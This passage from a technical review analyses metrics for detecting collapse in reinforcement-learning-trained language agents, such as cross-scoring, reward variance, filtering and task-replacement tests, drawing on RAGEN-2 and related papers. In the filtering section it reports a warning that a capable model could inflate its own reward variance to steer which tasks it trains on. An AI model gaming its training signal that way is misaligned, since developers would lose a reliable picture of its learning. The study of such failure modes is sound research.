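| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 1.6% |

An agent that could tell 10,000 kinds of task apart and now can tell only 100 apart has lost half of the information in its traces. With 8 inputs (P = 8), the estimate of that information falls by only about 2%, because eight random tasks will seldom include two of the same kind. Even an agent that can tell only eight kinds apart still retrieves the right input two times in three. A clear fall at P = 8 therefore indicates an advanced loss. With 64 inputs, retrieval accuracy already falls by a quarter when the agent can still tell 100 kinds apart.

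The same matrix can also give an upper estimate. Leaving the trace's own input out of the average removes the ceiling, and the result tends to be too high instead of too low, as long as the model is scoring its own traces. In the three-task example, this version gives 0.15 nats instead of 0.10. Two values this close would be informative over many batches. When traces are highly specific, the upper value becomes very large, and the two values together show only that the batch is too small.

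### Hard cases

Even a perfect estimate of input dependence would measure only whether a trace identifies its input, which doesn't always indicate whether the agent reasoned about the task.

Copying is the clearest example. Suppose a trace copies out the map and then adds a paragraph that would suit any map. If the copy has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95% under the right map and 30% under another, it favours the right map by 23 nats. Retrieval is then practically certain, and the per-sequence estimate reaches its ceiling whatever the rest of the trace contains. The per-token estimate may fall, since the copy adds length to a total that cannot exceed log P. Scoring only the text after the copy helps somewhat, but the copy has to be removed from the trace entirely, because otherwise the model may base its predictions on it rather than on the substituted input.

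The opposite problem arises when different tasks correctly lead to the same reasoning. For example, suppose an agent is given ten grids, seven with the goal on the right and three with it on the left. It reads each map correctly but writes only "go right" or "go left". Each "go right" fits seven maps equally well, so it is matched to its own map one time in seven. Overall accuracy is 20%, compared with 10% by chance, and the estimate is 0.61 nats, well below the ceiling of 2.30. The agent is working correctly, but its reasoning leaves out everything about the maps that doesn't affect the first move.

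An agent's retrieval accuracy could even fall because the agent improved. If it described every map in detail early in training, its accuracy might drop from nearly 100% to 20% as it learned to mention only what mattered. Judged by the score alone, this would look like template collapse. To check, a developer could write a short correct plan for each task and cross-score those plans in the same batch. If the plans are also matched to their own inputs only 20% of the time, the agent's 20% score is no cause for concern.

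Near-duplicate tasks lower the score even when traces are fully specific to their inputs. If a batch of eight consists of four pairs of identical puzzles, every trace fits two inputs equally well, so accuracy cannot exceed 50% on average and the estimate cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats. Recall@2 can distinguish this case from collapse, because it would still be 100% for fully specific traces but about 25% for a collapsed agent.

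A varied batch has the reverse effect. In a batch of four Sokoban puzzles and four FrozenLake maps, an agent with just one template for each game would score log 2, or 0.69 nats, and its reasoning would be matched to the right input 25% of the time, twice the chance rate. Wang and colleagues collect their 128 rollouts separately for each environment, which prevents this mixture. But a batch of shopping requests can still include both shirts and laptops, so an agent with one template per product type would earn some credit.

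Both effects can change the score from one step to the next just because the tasks have changed. Cross-scoring the same set of tasks throughout training would remove that source of noise. Developers who run regular evaluations already have suitable traces. *RAGEN-2*, for instance, evaluates each agent on a fixed set of 512 tasks per environment.

Later turns are harder to score. Before the first action, all 16 rollouts of a task share one input, so eight columns cover the whole batch. After that, each rollout has its own history of observations, actions and, in *RAGEN-2*, earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent opens its first trace with either "Let me plan" or "Step by step", chosen at random regardless of the map, and repeats that opening on every turn. Its second-turn trace then depends on which opening is in its context, so cross-scoring will show input dependence even though the map had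 no influence.

The score is correct about the context and misleading about the task. Information theory separates the two:

information about the context = information about the task + information about the history once the task is known

On the first turn there is no history, so the last term is zero. On later turns it can be large, because language models readily continue in the style of the text in their context. Removing earlier reasoning before scoring would reduce the term, but then the scoring context would differ from the one in which the model wrote the trace. Keeping the history and changing only the task description is more direct.

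The first-turn version is therefore easier to interpret, but it can't detect a fault that appears only later in a rollout, such as the more mechanical or conservative later turns that Wang and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. Reporting a score for each turn would at least show whether a high trajectory average comes mainly from the turns with the most history.

### When the scorer and the policy differ

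In the mathematical appendices of *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues define the scores with a fixed language model as the scorer, while the main text uses the model under training. They warn against reading the scores as exact entropies or mutual information unless the scorer matches the distribution that produced the traces.

The main text also states that the logged quantities satisfy the entropy identity. This is true by definition, so it doesn't test the scorer. The logged "total entropy" is minus the average marginal score, and the logged "within-task entropy" is minus the average matched score. Their difference is the estimate, so the identity would hold even if the scores came from an unrelated model.

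A mismatch can arise even when a model scores its own traces. Suppose a model gives the word "left" a probability of 52% and "right" 48% when the goal is on the left, and the reverse when the goal is on the right. If the software always picks the most probable word, the agent names the correct side every time. The trace then identifies the map completely and carries 0.69 nats of information about it. Cross-scoring uses the 52% and 48% probabilities, however, so it gives only 0.04 nats, along with a retrieval accuracy of 100%. The three-task example shows the same pattern, and here it persists however many traces the batch contains.

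Sampling at a low temperature, which makes probable words even more probable, causes a milder version of this effect. *RAGEN-2* uses a temperature of 0.5 in its evaluations. Anyone who cross-scores evaluation traces without applying the same temperature when computing the probabilities should expect an estimate that is too low.

Scoring with a fixed outside model makes early and late scores easier to compare, because the same model is used throughout training. But if the agent develops its own shorthand, the outside model may not connect it with the task, and the score will then fall even though the traces still depend on the input.

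A mismatched scorer can also make informative traces look collapsed. If one input raised the score of every trace by 5 nats, the scorer would match every trace to that input. In the three-task example, adding 5 to the column for task A would cut accuracy from 100% to 33% without changing the differences between the traces. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) discusses a similar problem in classification, where a language model picks the same label for nearly every question and so scores close to chance. It recommends checking the distribution of predictions, then fitting a simple correction on a small set of unlabelled examples, before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

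The corresponding check for cross-scoring would be to count how often each input gets the highest score. If one input gets it for most traces, that input may score highly with every trace, or the traces may have identical text. Subtracting each input's average score (its column mean) before comparing helps to separate these explanations. In the example, this correction brings retrieval accuracy back to 100%, but no correction could raise it above chance if the traces were all the same.

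### The cost of the extra scores

With 128 traces and 8 inputs, the matrix has 1,024 entries. Training already needs the probability of each trace under its own input, which accounts for 128 of them. The other 896 pair a trace with an input that did not produce it, and nothing in ordinary training computes those. In general the number of extra scores is P × G × (P − 1). For a fixed total of 128 traces, it grows quickly with the number of inputs:

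| Inputs × traces per input | Chance accuracy | Ceiling (nats) | Extra scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 16 | 12.5% | 2.08 | 896 |
| 32 × 4 | 3.1% | 3.47 | 3,968 |
| 64 × 2 | 1.6% | 4.16 | 8,064 |
| 128 × 1 | 0.8% | 4.85 | 16,256 |

*RAGEN-2* states that the scores reuse pairs from the training rollouts and "require no additional model or inference pass". They need no second model and no new rollouts. However, the claim about inference passes, read literally, conflicts with the method, because the model has to process each trace again under each substituted input. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the implementation, but that appendix contains experiments on filtering and doesn't explain how the scores avoid the extra passes.

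Its timings don't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues report that computing reward variance adds less than 0.1% to the time of a training step, but they give no such figure for cross-scoring. Without filtering, a step took between 89 and 92 seconds for all four combinations in the table. A full matrix for 128 inputs requires 18 times as many extra scores as one for 8, so either the timed steps did not include the full matrix or computing it took little time compared with the rest of the step.

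The extra computation is probably manageable at P = 8. Scoring existing text is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. If the context has 500 tokens and the trace 200, then 896 extra scores mean running the model over about 630,000 tokens. Storing the computations for each context and reusing them for all the traces can cut this to about 180,000. Without this reuse, the first-turn version adds the equivalent of seven passes over the first turns. In rollouts with five turns of similar length, that is about 1.4 passes over the whole batch, without the more compute-intensive step of updating the model.

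The trajectory version can require far more computation. Since every rollout has its own context after the first action, comparing each of 128 traces with all 128 contexts takes 16,256 extra scores for a single turn. Using one context to represent each task would bring this back to 896, but the measurement would then depend on which rollout supplied the context. *RAGEN-2* doesn't specify how it makes that choice.

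Developers can also score fewer traces. Scoring two per task in a batch of 8 takes only 112 extra scores, and running the check every tenth step reduces the average to about 11 per step. With the 896 extra scores that the full matrix needs at P = 8, they could instead compare 14 traces with 65 inputs each, which would double the ceiling but make the average noisier.

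## Reward variance within a task

*Within-task reward variance* is the variance of reward across the rollouts of one group. Training already produces these rewards, so computing their variance takes almost no time, whereas cross-scoring needs extra passes through the model. The variance ignores the text of the reasoning and measures only whether repeated attempts at a task earn different rewards, which they must for the model to learn anything from comparing them.

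### The Echo Trap

In the 2025 paper *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues found that agents in the two-option game and in Sokoban improved early in training and then collapsed. They call this pattern the *Echo Trap*. The model trains on text it wrote itself, and reward reinforces a few phrasings until the model repeats them and stops exploring. In one version of the game, the options are called Dragon and Phoenix, and the agent has to guess from the names which one gives more reward. Before training, the model wrote guesses about what each creature symbolises. At step 150, the published traces are near-copies of one sentence in which the model states that it will pick Dragon, without giving a reason.

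In template collapse, by contrast, the traces for one task still vary. The repeated sentence also accompanied the right choice, Dragon, which gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. Its average reward of 0.25 is higher than the 0.15 that Phoenix always gives.

Wang and colleagues looked for signals that moved before the average reward did. Their runs with PPO gave these approximate training steps:

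| Environment | Standard deviation of reward | Average reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at 40 | Collapses at 90 | Spikes at 90 |
| Two-option game | Reaches its lowest point at 70 | Peaks at 120 | Spikes at 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses at 10 | Collapses at 10 | Spikes at 110 |

The standard deviation gave about 50 steps of warning in FrozenLake and none in Sokoban. In the two-option game, it was lowest 50 steps before the average reward peaked, so stopping the run there would have been too early. This low point may have been part of healthy learning. The standard deviation is 0 when an agent always chooses the safe option, 0.31 when it chooses each option half the time, and 0.43 when it always chooses the risky one. Wang and colleagues describe agents that prefer the safe option at first and move to the risky one later, which would produce such a dip.

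Entropy fell steadily in the successful GRPO run on FrozenLake, but it rose rapidly or moved erratically in the GRPO runs that collapsed, on Sokoban and the two-option game. The warning sign was therefore how entropy changed during training rather than a low value.

PPO reached higher success than GRPO in Sokoban and the two-option game and collapsed later, probably because its critic gives smoother estimates of future reward. GRPO was more stable in FrozenLake. Moves in the version tested usually slip, so similar positions can lead to very different outcomes, which a critic has trouble predicting. Both algorithms worked in WebShop, where the model already did well at the start of training.

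### Equal rewards and the task gradient

The *task gradient* is the part of the update that comes from reward. For one task, it is the average over rollouts of A × s, where A is the advantage and s is the *score function*, the change to the model's parameters that would most increase the log-probability of the rollout's text. If all rewards in a group are equal, every A is zero and so is the task gradient, even if the rollouts reached those rewards in very different ways.

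*RAGEN-2* gives a bound for the cases in between. Suppose that A is the reward minus its mean for the task, without further scaling. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of A is the standard deviation of reward, so

size of task gradient ≤ √(within-task reward variance) × √(average of ‖s‖²)

For example, a group might contain eight rollouts, each with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. C is the second factor, the score-function term.

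| Successes | Standard deviation | Reward minus mean | Ceiling on task gradient | Advantages in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All 0 | 0 | All 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.875 once, −0.125 seven times | 0.33 C | +2.65 once, −0.38 seven times |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 and −0.5, four times each | 0.5 C | +1 and −1, four times each |
| 8 | 0 | All 0 | 0 | All 0 |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, GRPO's formula divides zero by zero. *TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, sets the advantage to 0 in this case to avoid amplifying rounding errors.

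As the last column shows, GRPO's task gradient can stay strong even when reward variance is low. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so its advantages have a root mean square of 1 in any group whose rewards differ at all. The ceiling therefore stays at C however small the differences are, unless they are so small that the constant that software adds to the denominator dominates. But low variance makes the gradient noisier. Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards contain noise, the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a floor proportional to 1/variance.

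In Sokoban the effect could be considerable. Each action lowers the reward by 0.1, so if no rollout solves the puzzle but half use five actions and half use ten, the rewards are −0.5 and −1.0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group where half of the rollouts succeed. It would then reinforce giving up sooner as strongly as it reinforces solving the puzzle in that other group.

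High variance does not guarantee a strong task gradient either. Suppose an agent writes the same text in all 16 attempts at the two-option game, picks Dragon each time and wins four times. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.43, but the four advantages of +1.7 and the twelve of −0.6 all apply to the same text, so they cancel, apart from rounding.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Wang and colleagues use the bound to explain template collapse. Their argument has four steps:

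1. When reward variance on a task is low, the task gradient is weak.
2. The gradients of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus are as large on that task as on any other.
3. These two terms therefore dominate the update, and they push reasoning in a direction that does not depend on the input.
4. Over many updates, input dependence falls, while the entropy bonus can keep within-task entropy high.

The bound proves that the task gradient is weak if the advantage is the reward minus its mean for the task. Neither main algorithm computes the advantage exactly this way. GRPO rescales it, and PPO instead subtracts a critic's prediction, which can be wrong even when all the rewards are equal.

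Wang and colleagues sorted training tasks by reward variance into six equal buckets and measured the gradients in each directly. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest bucket to the highest, while the combined gradient of the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed flat. This supports the first two steps, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the lowest buckets. The main text says that task gradients there "nearly vanish", while the plot's caption says that they remain substantial but carry almost no useful signal. If the caption is right, noise from the reward or the critic may do as much harm on these tasks as the KL penalty and entropy bonus.

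Wang and colleagues assume that the remaining update ignores the input. They compare only the sizes of gradients across buckets, and two gradients of equal size can push the reasoning for two tasks in opposite directions. They also concede that the reward signal and the regularisation may not separate as cleanly as their account assumes.

The paper only partly proves that input dependence falls. Its result on mixing in traces from a shared stock assumes that such a stock exists. Another theorem shows that if updates are pure noise, the expected squared distance of the parameters from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates. This means that the model drifts, but not that it drifts towards the same text for every task.

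The name of the argument comes from a further bound. The signal-to-noise ratio of the estimated task gradient is at most

√G × √(within-task reward variance) / σ

where G is the number of rollouts in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the part of the reward that is pure chance. In Sokoban the same actions always earn the same reward, so σ is zero and the bound says nothing, although much of the evidence comes from that game. At the other extreme, if chance alone decides the reward, the variance equals σ² and the bound is √G, or 4 for 16 rollouts, while the true ratio is zero.

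### Does the KL penalty ignore the input?

The KL penalty does not depend on reward, but it does depend on the input, because it compares the trained model with the reference model given the same context. Suppose the reference model names the correct side for both the map with the goal on the left and the map with the goal on the right, while the trained model now writes the same stock paragraph for both. The penalty then pulls the trained model's reasoning towards "left" for the first map and towards "right" for the second, which works against template collapse.

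This example agrees with the same paper's theorem that staying close to the reference model preserves that model's input dependence. It also agrees with one of the paper's experiments, where Wang and colleagues report that the dependence scores stayed stable in a run with KL regularisation, as they did with entropy regularisation.

The KL penalty can still hold the trained model to generic reasoning if the reference model writes that way, as a small model might in an unfamiliar game. It also slows useful change. In *RAGEN*, removing the penalty from PPO raised success and delayed collapse. When the later paper varied the penalty's strength, stronger settings kept the model near its reference without raising input dependence.

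The entropy bonus fits the argument better because it rewards variety regardless of content, though it can either raise or lower input dependence. None of the published experiments runs the direct test, which is to train only on low-variance tasks with both regularisers switched off. If input dependence still fell, the regularisers could not be the cause.

### The quartile and noise experiments

In the closest test, which varied the tasks, Wang and colleagues sorted the groups in each Sokoban batch into quartiles by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quartile.

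| Quartile | Published range of reward variance | Success | Dependence score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The dependence score falls from each quartile to the next. The paper says that success does too, but the lowest quartile solved one or two more of the 512 evaluation puzzles than the third. Chance could explain both that difference and the gap between the top two quartiles. The only clear difference in success is between the upper and lower halves.

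The ranges help to explain that. They must be standard deviations, because a group with equal numbers of successes and failures has a variance of at least 25. One success or one failure among 16 attempts gives a standard deviation of at least 2.5. So in each group in the two lower quartiles, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, and the small differences in reward probably came from step costs and other minor penalties. The experiment shows that a model learns Sokoban far better from groups with mixed outcomes.

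Wang and colleagues go further and claim a complete causal chain from reward variance through gradient quality to input-dependent reasoning. But selecting tasks by reward variance also means selecting them by difficulty. With success rates this low, most groups with uniform rewards probably came from puzzles that the model could not solve at all, and a model trained only on those puzzles may lose input dependence for reasons unrelated to the KL penalty or entropy bonus. The decline was also partial. If the score is retrieval accuracy, 0.73 is still about six times the chance rate for 8 inputs.

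In another experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the randomness of moves in FrozenLake from 0% to 100%, training agents with and without a filter that keeps only tasks with high reward variance. Median success fell in both conditions. Filtering had a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but the gap closed at 80–100%.

This limit arises because reward variance can come entirely from chance. If an agent moves at random, reward variance is highest on maps where a random walk reaches the goal half the time. Selecting tasks for high variance then favors those whose outcomes depend most on chance.

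The paper also states that input dependence fell steadily as noise increased, but the plot it cites shows success rates. Even if input dependence did fall, that would only weakly support the signal-to-noise argument. Noise makes an agent's moves matter less, which gives it less reason to plan around the map, so its reasoning could become generic even if nothing were wrong with the gradients.

### Filtering by reward variance

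If groups with uniform rewards contribute little to learning and may harm it, the obvious remedy is to leave them out of the update. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups with zero reward variance after the rollouts finish and replaces them with new tasks. *RAGEN* went further and kept only the tasks with the highest standard deviation in reward. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of the rollouts extended the stable phase from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% avoided collapse, while GRPO benefited only modestly from the filtering.

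*RAGEN-2* replaced the fixed share with an adaptive rule. It ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the batch's total variance. Suppose eight tasks, with eight rollouts each, have 4, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 successes. The first four have variances of 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.11, and the rest have zero. The first three add up to 86% of the total, so the rule keeps four tasks. In one Sokoban comparison, it kept 3.2 of 8 tasks on average. Because fewer rollouts enter the update, training steps took 26–41% less time.

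Filtering raised peak success in 30 of the 40 combinations of model, algorithm and task that Wang and colleagues list. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, success rose from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. Peak success fell in eight combinations, by 1.2 points or less in seven of them. In the eighth, GRPO on FrozenLake, it fell by 3.0 points, and a separate comparison found a drop of 5.0 points.

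A proposed explanation for that exception is that the tasks in the FrozenLake batch had similar variances, so the filter had little basis for choosing between them and mostly discarded data. The ratio of the spread of the variances to their mean was 0.33 in FrozenLake, compared with 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped. A developer can compute this ratio from one batch before training, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

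Other results leave the size and cause of the gain uncertain. The unfiltered Sokoban baseline scores 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% in different experiments with apparently the same set-up, so single runs vary by several points. An unfiltered run with one attempt at each of 128 puzzles reached 23.6%, the same as a filtered run with 16 attempts at each of 8, so greater task variety achieved the same gain as filtering in that comparison. When Wang and colleagues kept only the half of the groups with the lowest variance, the model reached 29%, compared with 44% for the highest half and 17% without filtering. The improvement over the unfiltered run is hard to reconcile with the idea that the damage to training comes from low-variance groups.

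Filtering leaves out tasks that the agent cannot yet do and tasks it already does reliably, so the filtered gradient is generally a biased estimate of the gradient for the full set of tasks. Wang and colleagues warn that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration, and that a capable model could inflate its own reward variance to influence which tasks are selected.

### What a low value can mean

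As a gauge of degradation, reward variance has a more basic problem, which is that good and bad states produce the same reading.

| State of the agent on a task | Average reward | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| It has mastered the task | Near the maximum | Near zero |
| The task is hopeless for it | Near the minimum | Near zero |
| It always acts the same way, and the outcome is certain | Any value | Zero |
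| It always acts the same way, and the outcome depends on chance | Usually in between | Can be high |
| It tries different actions, and some work better | In between | High |

The group's average reward distinguishes a task the agent has mastered from one it cannot solve. Detecting frozen behaviour requires comparing the actions themselves, for instance by counting the distinct action sequences in the group. *RC-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for agents that call software tools over several turns, describes how this freezing can begin before reinforcement learning. Heavy training on demonstrations can make one course of action so probable that the model's rollouts are nearly identical, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

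*RAGEN-2* uses reward variance as an automatic alarm, stopping training if the variance stays below 10% of its early average for five iterations in a row. If the reward is 1 or 0, an agent that improved from 50% to 98% success on every task would trigger the alarm, because its reward variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.02.

In hard environments, reward variance within a task rises as the agent improves. Variance is highest at 50% success, so it increases when an agent goes from 5% to 30%. That may be why Wang and colleagues find that reward variance correlates with reward at 0.63, but hardly at all with entropy (−0.14) or response length (0.12).

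Small groups also make the variance estimate noisy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task will produce a group of eight attempts with identical rewards in 43% of cases, so one group with zero variance is weak evidence about that task. Averages over many groups or several steps are more reliable.

Reward variance also does not measure the quality of the agent's reasoning. It can be high for an agent that writes the same paragraph for every map and chooses moves partly at random, and zero for an agent that describes each map accurately and solves every one.

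### Learning from groups with equal outcomes

Groups with equal outcomes are common. On ALFWorld, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, found that they made up 59–64% of training groups. The mix changed greatly during the run with their own method:

| Outcome of the group | First 20 updates | Last 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout failed | 46.3% | 5.6% |
| Mixed | 42.2% | 24.1% |
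| Every rollout succeeded | 11.6% | 70.3% |

The share of groups with zero variance rose from about 58% to 76%. A developer who watched only that share would have seen the signal weaken, even though the run's final model solved 91% of unseen tasks.

Groups in which every rollout succeeds call for a different response from groups in which every rollout fails. If all succeed, the model has little left to learn from the outcome. If all fail, there is no success to reinforce, and *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes the difficulty as finding behaviour that the model seldom tries. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and relative performance. Part of that correlation holds by definition, because failing every attempt at more problems is itself worse performance.

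Some methods try to avoid wasting computation on uniform groups. GRESO uses tasks' rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which tasks will produce such groups. *Selective Rollout* looks for signs of them partway through the rollouts, while the rollouts can still be stopped.

Other methods look for differences between rollouts in a group that the final reward does not reflect. GiGPO compares steps that several rollouts took from the same state, and gives a step less credit for a success the further away that success is. This can distinguish a direct route from a detour when both succeed. But *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that GiGPO cannot help when every rollout fails, because a discounted reward of zero is still zero.

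FAULT, a method from Zhu and colleagues, adds information from outside the reward. After each rollout, the model lists its errors, naming and quoting the step for each one, and a program rejects any entry whose quote does not match the step. A regression on recent mixed groups then estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure. FAULT penalizes the cited steps in proportion to these estimates and caps the penalties so that successes still score above failures.

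With the same starting model, 41% of ALFWorld groups gave a usable signal under GRPO, 72% under GiGPO and 95% under FAULT. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because FAULT's is based on the size of its penalties and the other two on advantages. On 134 unseen tasks, GRPO succeeded 71.6% of the time, GiGPO 80.6% and FAULT 91.0%. But FAULT scored lower than both on short question-answering tasks with a search tool. Before reinforcement learning, the model's diagnoses for FAULT placed the main error within two steps of the right position only 48% of the time.

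With such methods, reward variance within a group no longer shows how much the model can learn from a batch. In plain GRPO, a group with zero reward variance contributes no task gradient, but in FAULT, most groups have zero variance in their final reward and nearly all of them still contribute. A developer using such a method would have to track the spread of the advantages instead.

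## Replacing or hiding the task description

To test whether an agent's next action depends on what the user asked for, a tester can change the task description, hold the rest of the context fixed and check whether the action changes. This is more direct than measuring reward variance or cross-scoring, neither of which shows whether the action depends on the task. An agent whose actions change when they should has *task sensitivity*. The tester can hide the task behind a meaningless placeholder or replace it with a different task. Liu and colleagues did both, and most of the evidence on language agents comes from their work.

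### Hiding the task

Liu and colleagues took 400 decision points from real rollouts, 150 each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 100 from WebShop. At each one they replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, the current observation, the available actions and the operating instructions unchanged. They removed the agent's earlier reasoning, which could have revealed the task. The prompt asked for some analysis and then either an action or a question to the user. Five existing models gave ten responses to each prompt, and this share of the responses were actions:

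| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol produced a question in 63.3% of its ScienceWorld responses but in only 5.4% of its WebShop responses. The two smaller Qwen models produced no questions in WebShop.

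How often GPT-5.6-Sol acted depended on whether recent events pointed to an obvious next step. An agent that has just picked up a book and walked to a shelf can put the book there, and a shopper who has selected every option can buy the product. At other points the agent still has to choose an object, a destination or a product option. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was an obvious next step and in 28.9% when there was not. The figures were 60.2% and 1.8% in ScienceWorld, and 100% and 89.2% in WebShop. So in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld it mostly asked when it lacked an obvious next step, rather than whenever it lacked a goal. Qwen3-8B acted in over 95% of ALFWorld responses in both situations.

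The sorting of decision points was exploratory in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where people reviewed the labels afterwards. Liu and colleagues finalized the labels before the models responded only in WebShop, where the difference for GPT-5.6-Sol was smallest.

### When acting without a task is a fault

Acting without a task can be harmless. An agent that reads a thermometer or opens a cupboard gathers information and commits the user to very little. Putting an object on the wrong shelf is worse but usually reversible, while a purchase ends the shopping task. In ScienceWorld, many of the obvious next steps were to wait or to look at something. The overall action rates above are therefore hard to interpret, because they do not separate actions that depend on the goal from actions that gather information.

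In WebShop, the rest of the prompt still contained a step budget and guidelines on when to stop browsing, which could push a model to act. The history can reveal the goal too. If an agent has cleaned a plate and carried it to a cupboard, the user probably wants a clean plate there.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues examined when failing to ask does harm. They ran whole episodes with a damaged task description and scored them against the original goal. An agent that asked about the missing requirement received the full task. In ALFWorld, the damage often left the essentials in place, for example by shortening "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked a question there, yet its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%.

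In ScienceWorld, the damage removed information that the agent could not infer, such as which box to use for which result. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It solved 62 episodes with the full task but failed them with the damaged one, and it asked no questions in 59 of those failures. Across all models and environments, agents asked no questions in 82.2% of the 2,250 episodes where they could ask about a damaged task.

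Hiding the task is also a poor guide to how an agent would respond to a different one. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, provide examples. They learn mainly from demonstrations, so they are evidence about test design rather than about reinforcement learning. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two such models reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little to one naming an absent object. A test that only hid the instruction would have made both models appear sensitive to its content. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), by contrast, a robot model told to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was replaced with "xxx".

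### Replacing the task

Replacement gives the agent a complete new task that makes the originally recorded action wrong. Suppose that a recorded shopper clicked on "blue" on a product page. The tester changes the request to red, keeps the page and the history, and samples five responses. If two click on blue, two click on red and one goes back to the search page, the *source-action persistence* is 40%:

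source-action persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action / all sampled responses

Liu and colleagues built 458 such cases: 161 in ALFWorld, 125 in ScienceWorld and 172 in WebShop. They used them to test seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, before and during 800 updates of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The averages over the seven models were:

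| Environment | Before training | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2.0% | 7.3% | 29.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| WebShop | 5.3% | 5.5% | 14.8% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The largest rise was from 6.0% to 55.0%, for Ministral-8B in ALFWorld. Persistence fell only for Qwen3-4B in WebShop, from 10.0% to 8.6%. Larger Qwen models did not reliably end with lower persistence. In ALFWorld, the 32-billion-parameter model ended at 18.9% and the 8-billion-parameter model at 14.3%.

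The effect remained after training on a mixture of all three environments. After 2,400 updates, Qwen3-8B repeated the recorded action in 7.2% of ALFWorld responses, 5.9% of ScienceWorld responses and 11.4% of WebShop responses. The ALFWorld rate is half that of the same model trained on ALFWorld alone, but the other two are nearly as high as with separate training. Persistence also rose when the demonstrations restated the task before each action.

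Most of this evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning there is one model, Qwen3-4B, which Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO for 200 updates in each environment:

| Environment | Before training | After 800 updates of fine-tuning | After 200 updates of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

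The ScienceWorld rise under GRPO is small in absolute terms, from 3 responses to 16 out of 625. The WebShop rise is large, and fine-tuning the same model produced no rise there. In separate GRPO runs with the same set-up, the model solved 70.4% of shopping tasks in product categories it had not trained on. That success rate alone would give a developer little reason to suspect that the agent repeats an unsuitable click in a third of the replacement cases.

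Liu and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning results arise because a model can predict a recorded purchase either by checking the product against the request or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks. Both lower the training loss on that example, so the loss doesn't favour checking the request. A similar argument could apply to reinforcement learning when the history predicts the rewarded action, but this research doesn't test it.

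### What persistence leaves out

Persistence can rise without an agent becoming less sensitive to the task. Before training, a model may rarely choose the recorded action under any task, because it doesn't know the environment or because it makes formatting errors that leave no readable action, which counts as a non-match. Suppose it picks the recorded action 5% of the time under the original task and 1% under the replacement, and training raises these rates to 80% and 15%. Persistence has risen fifteenfold, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 4 percentage points to 65.

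Liu and colleagues do not report the match rate under the original task at each checkpoint, which is needed to decide between these interpretations. The rise from update 20 onwards makes formatting a less likely explanation, but the models were presumably still getting better at reproducing demonstrations. Under either interpretation, the final figures show that the fine-tuned agent is unreliable, because it takes the old action in 29% of cases where that action is wrong.

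Low persistence can also hide errors, because the measure counts any action other than the recorded one as a change. Liu and colleagues checked how often the model trained on the mixture took one particular next step known to lead to the new goal. It did so in 77.8% of WebShop responses and repeated the old action in 11.4%, leaving about 11% that did neither. In ALFWorld the figures were 13.3% and 7.2%, leaving about 80%. Some of these other actions probably led to the goal by another route, but others may have been mistakes unrelated to the old task.

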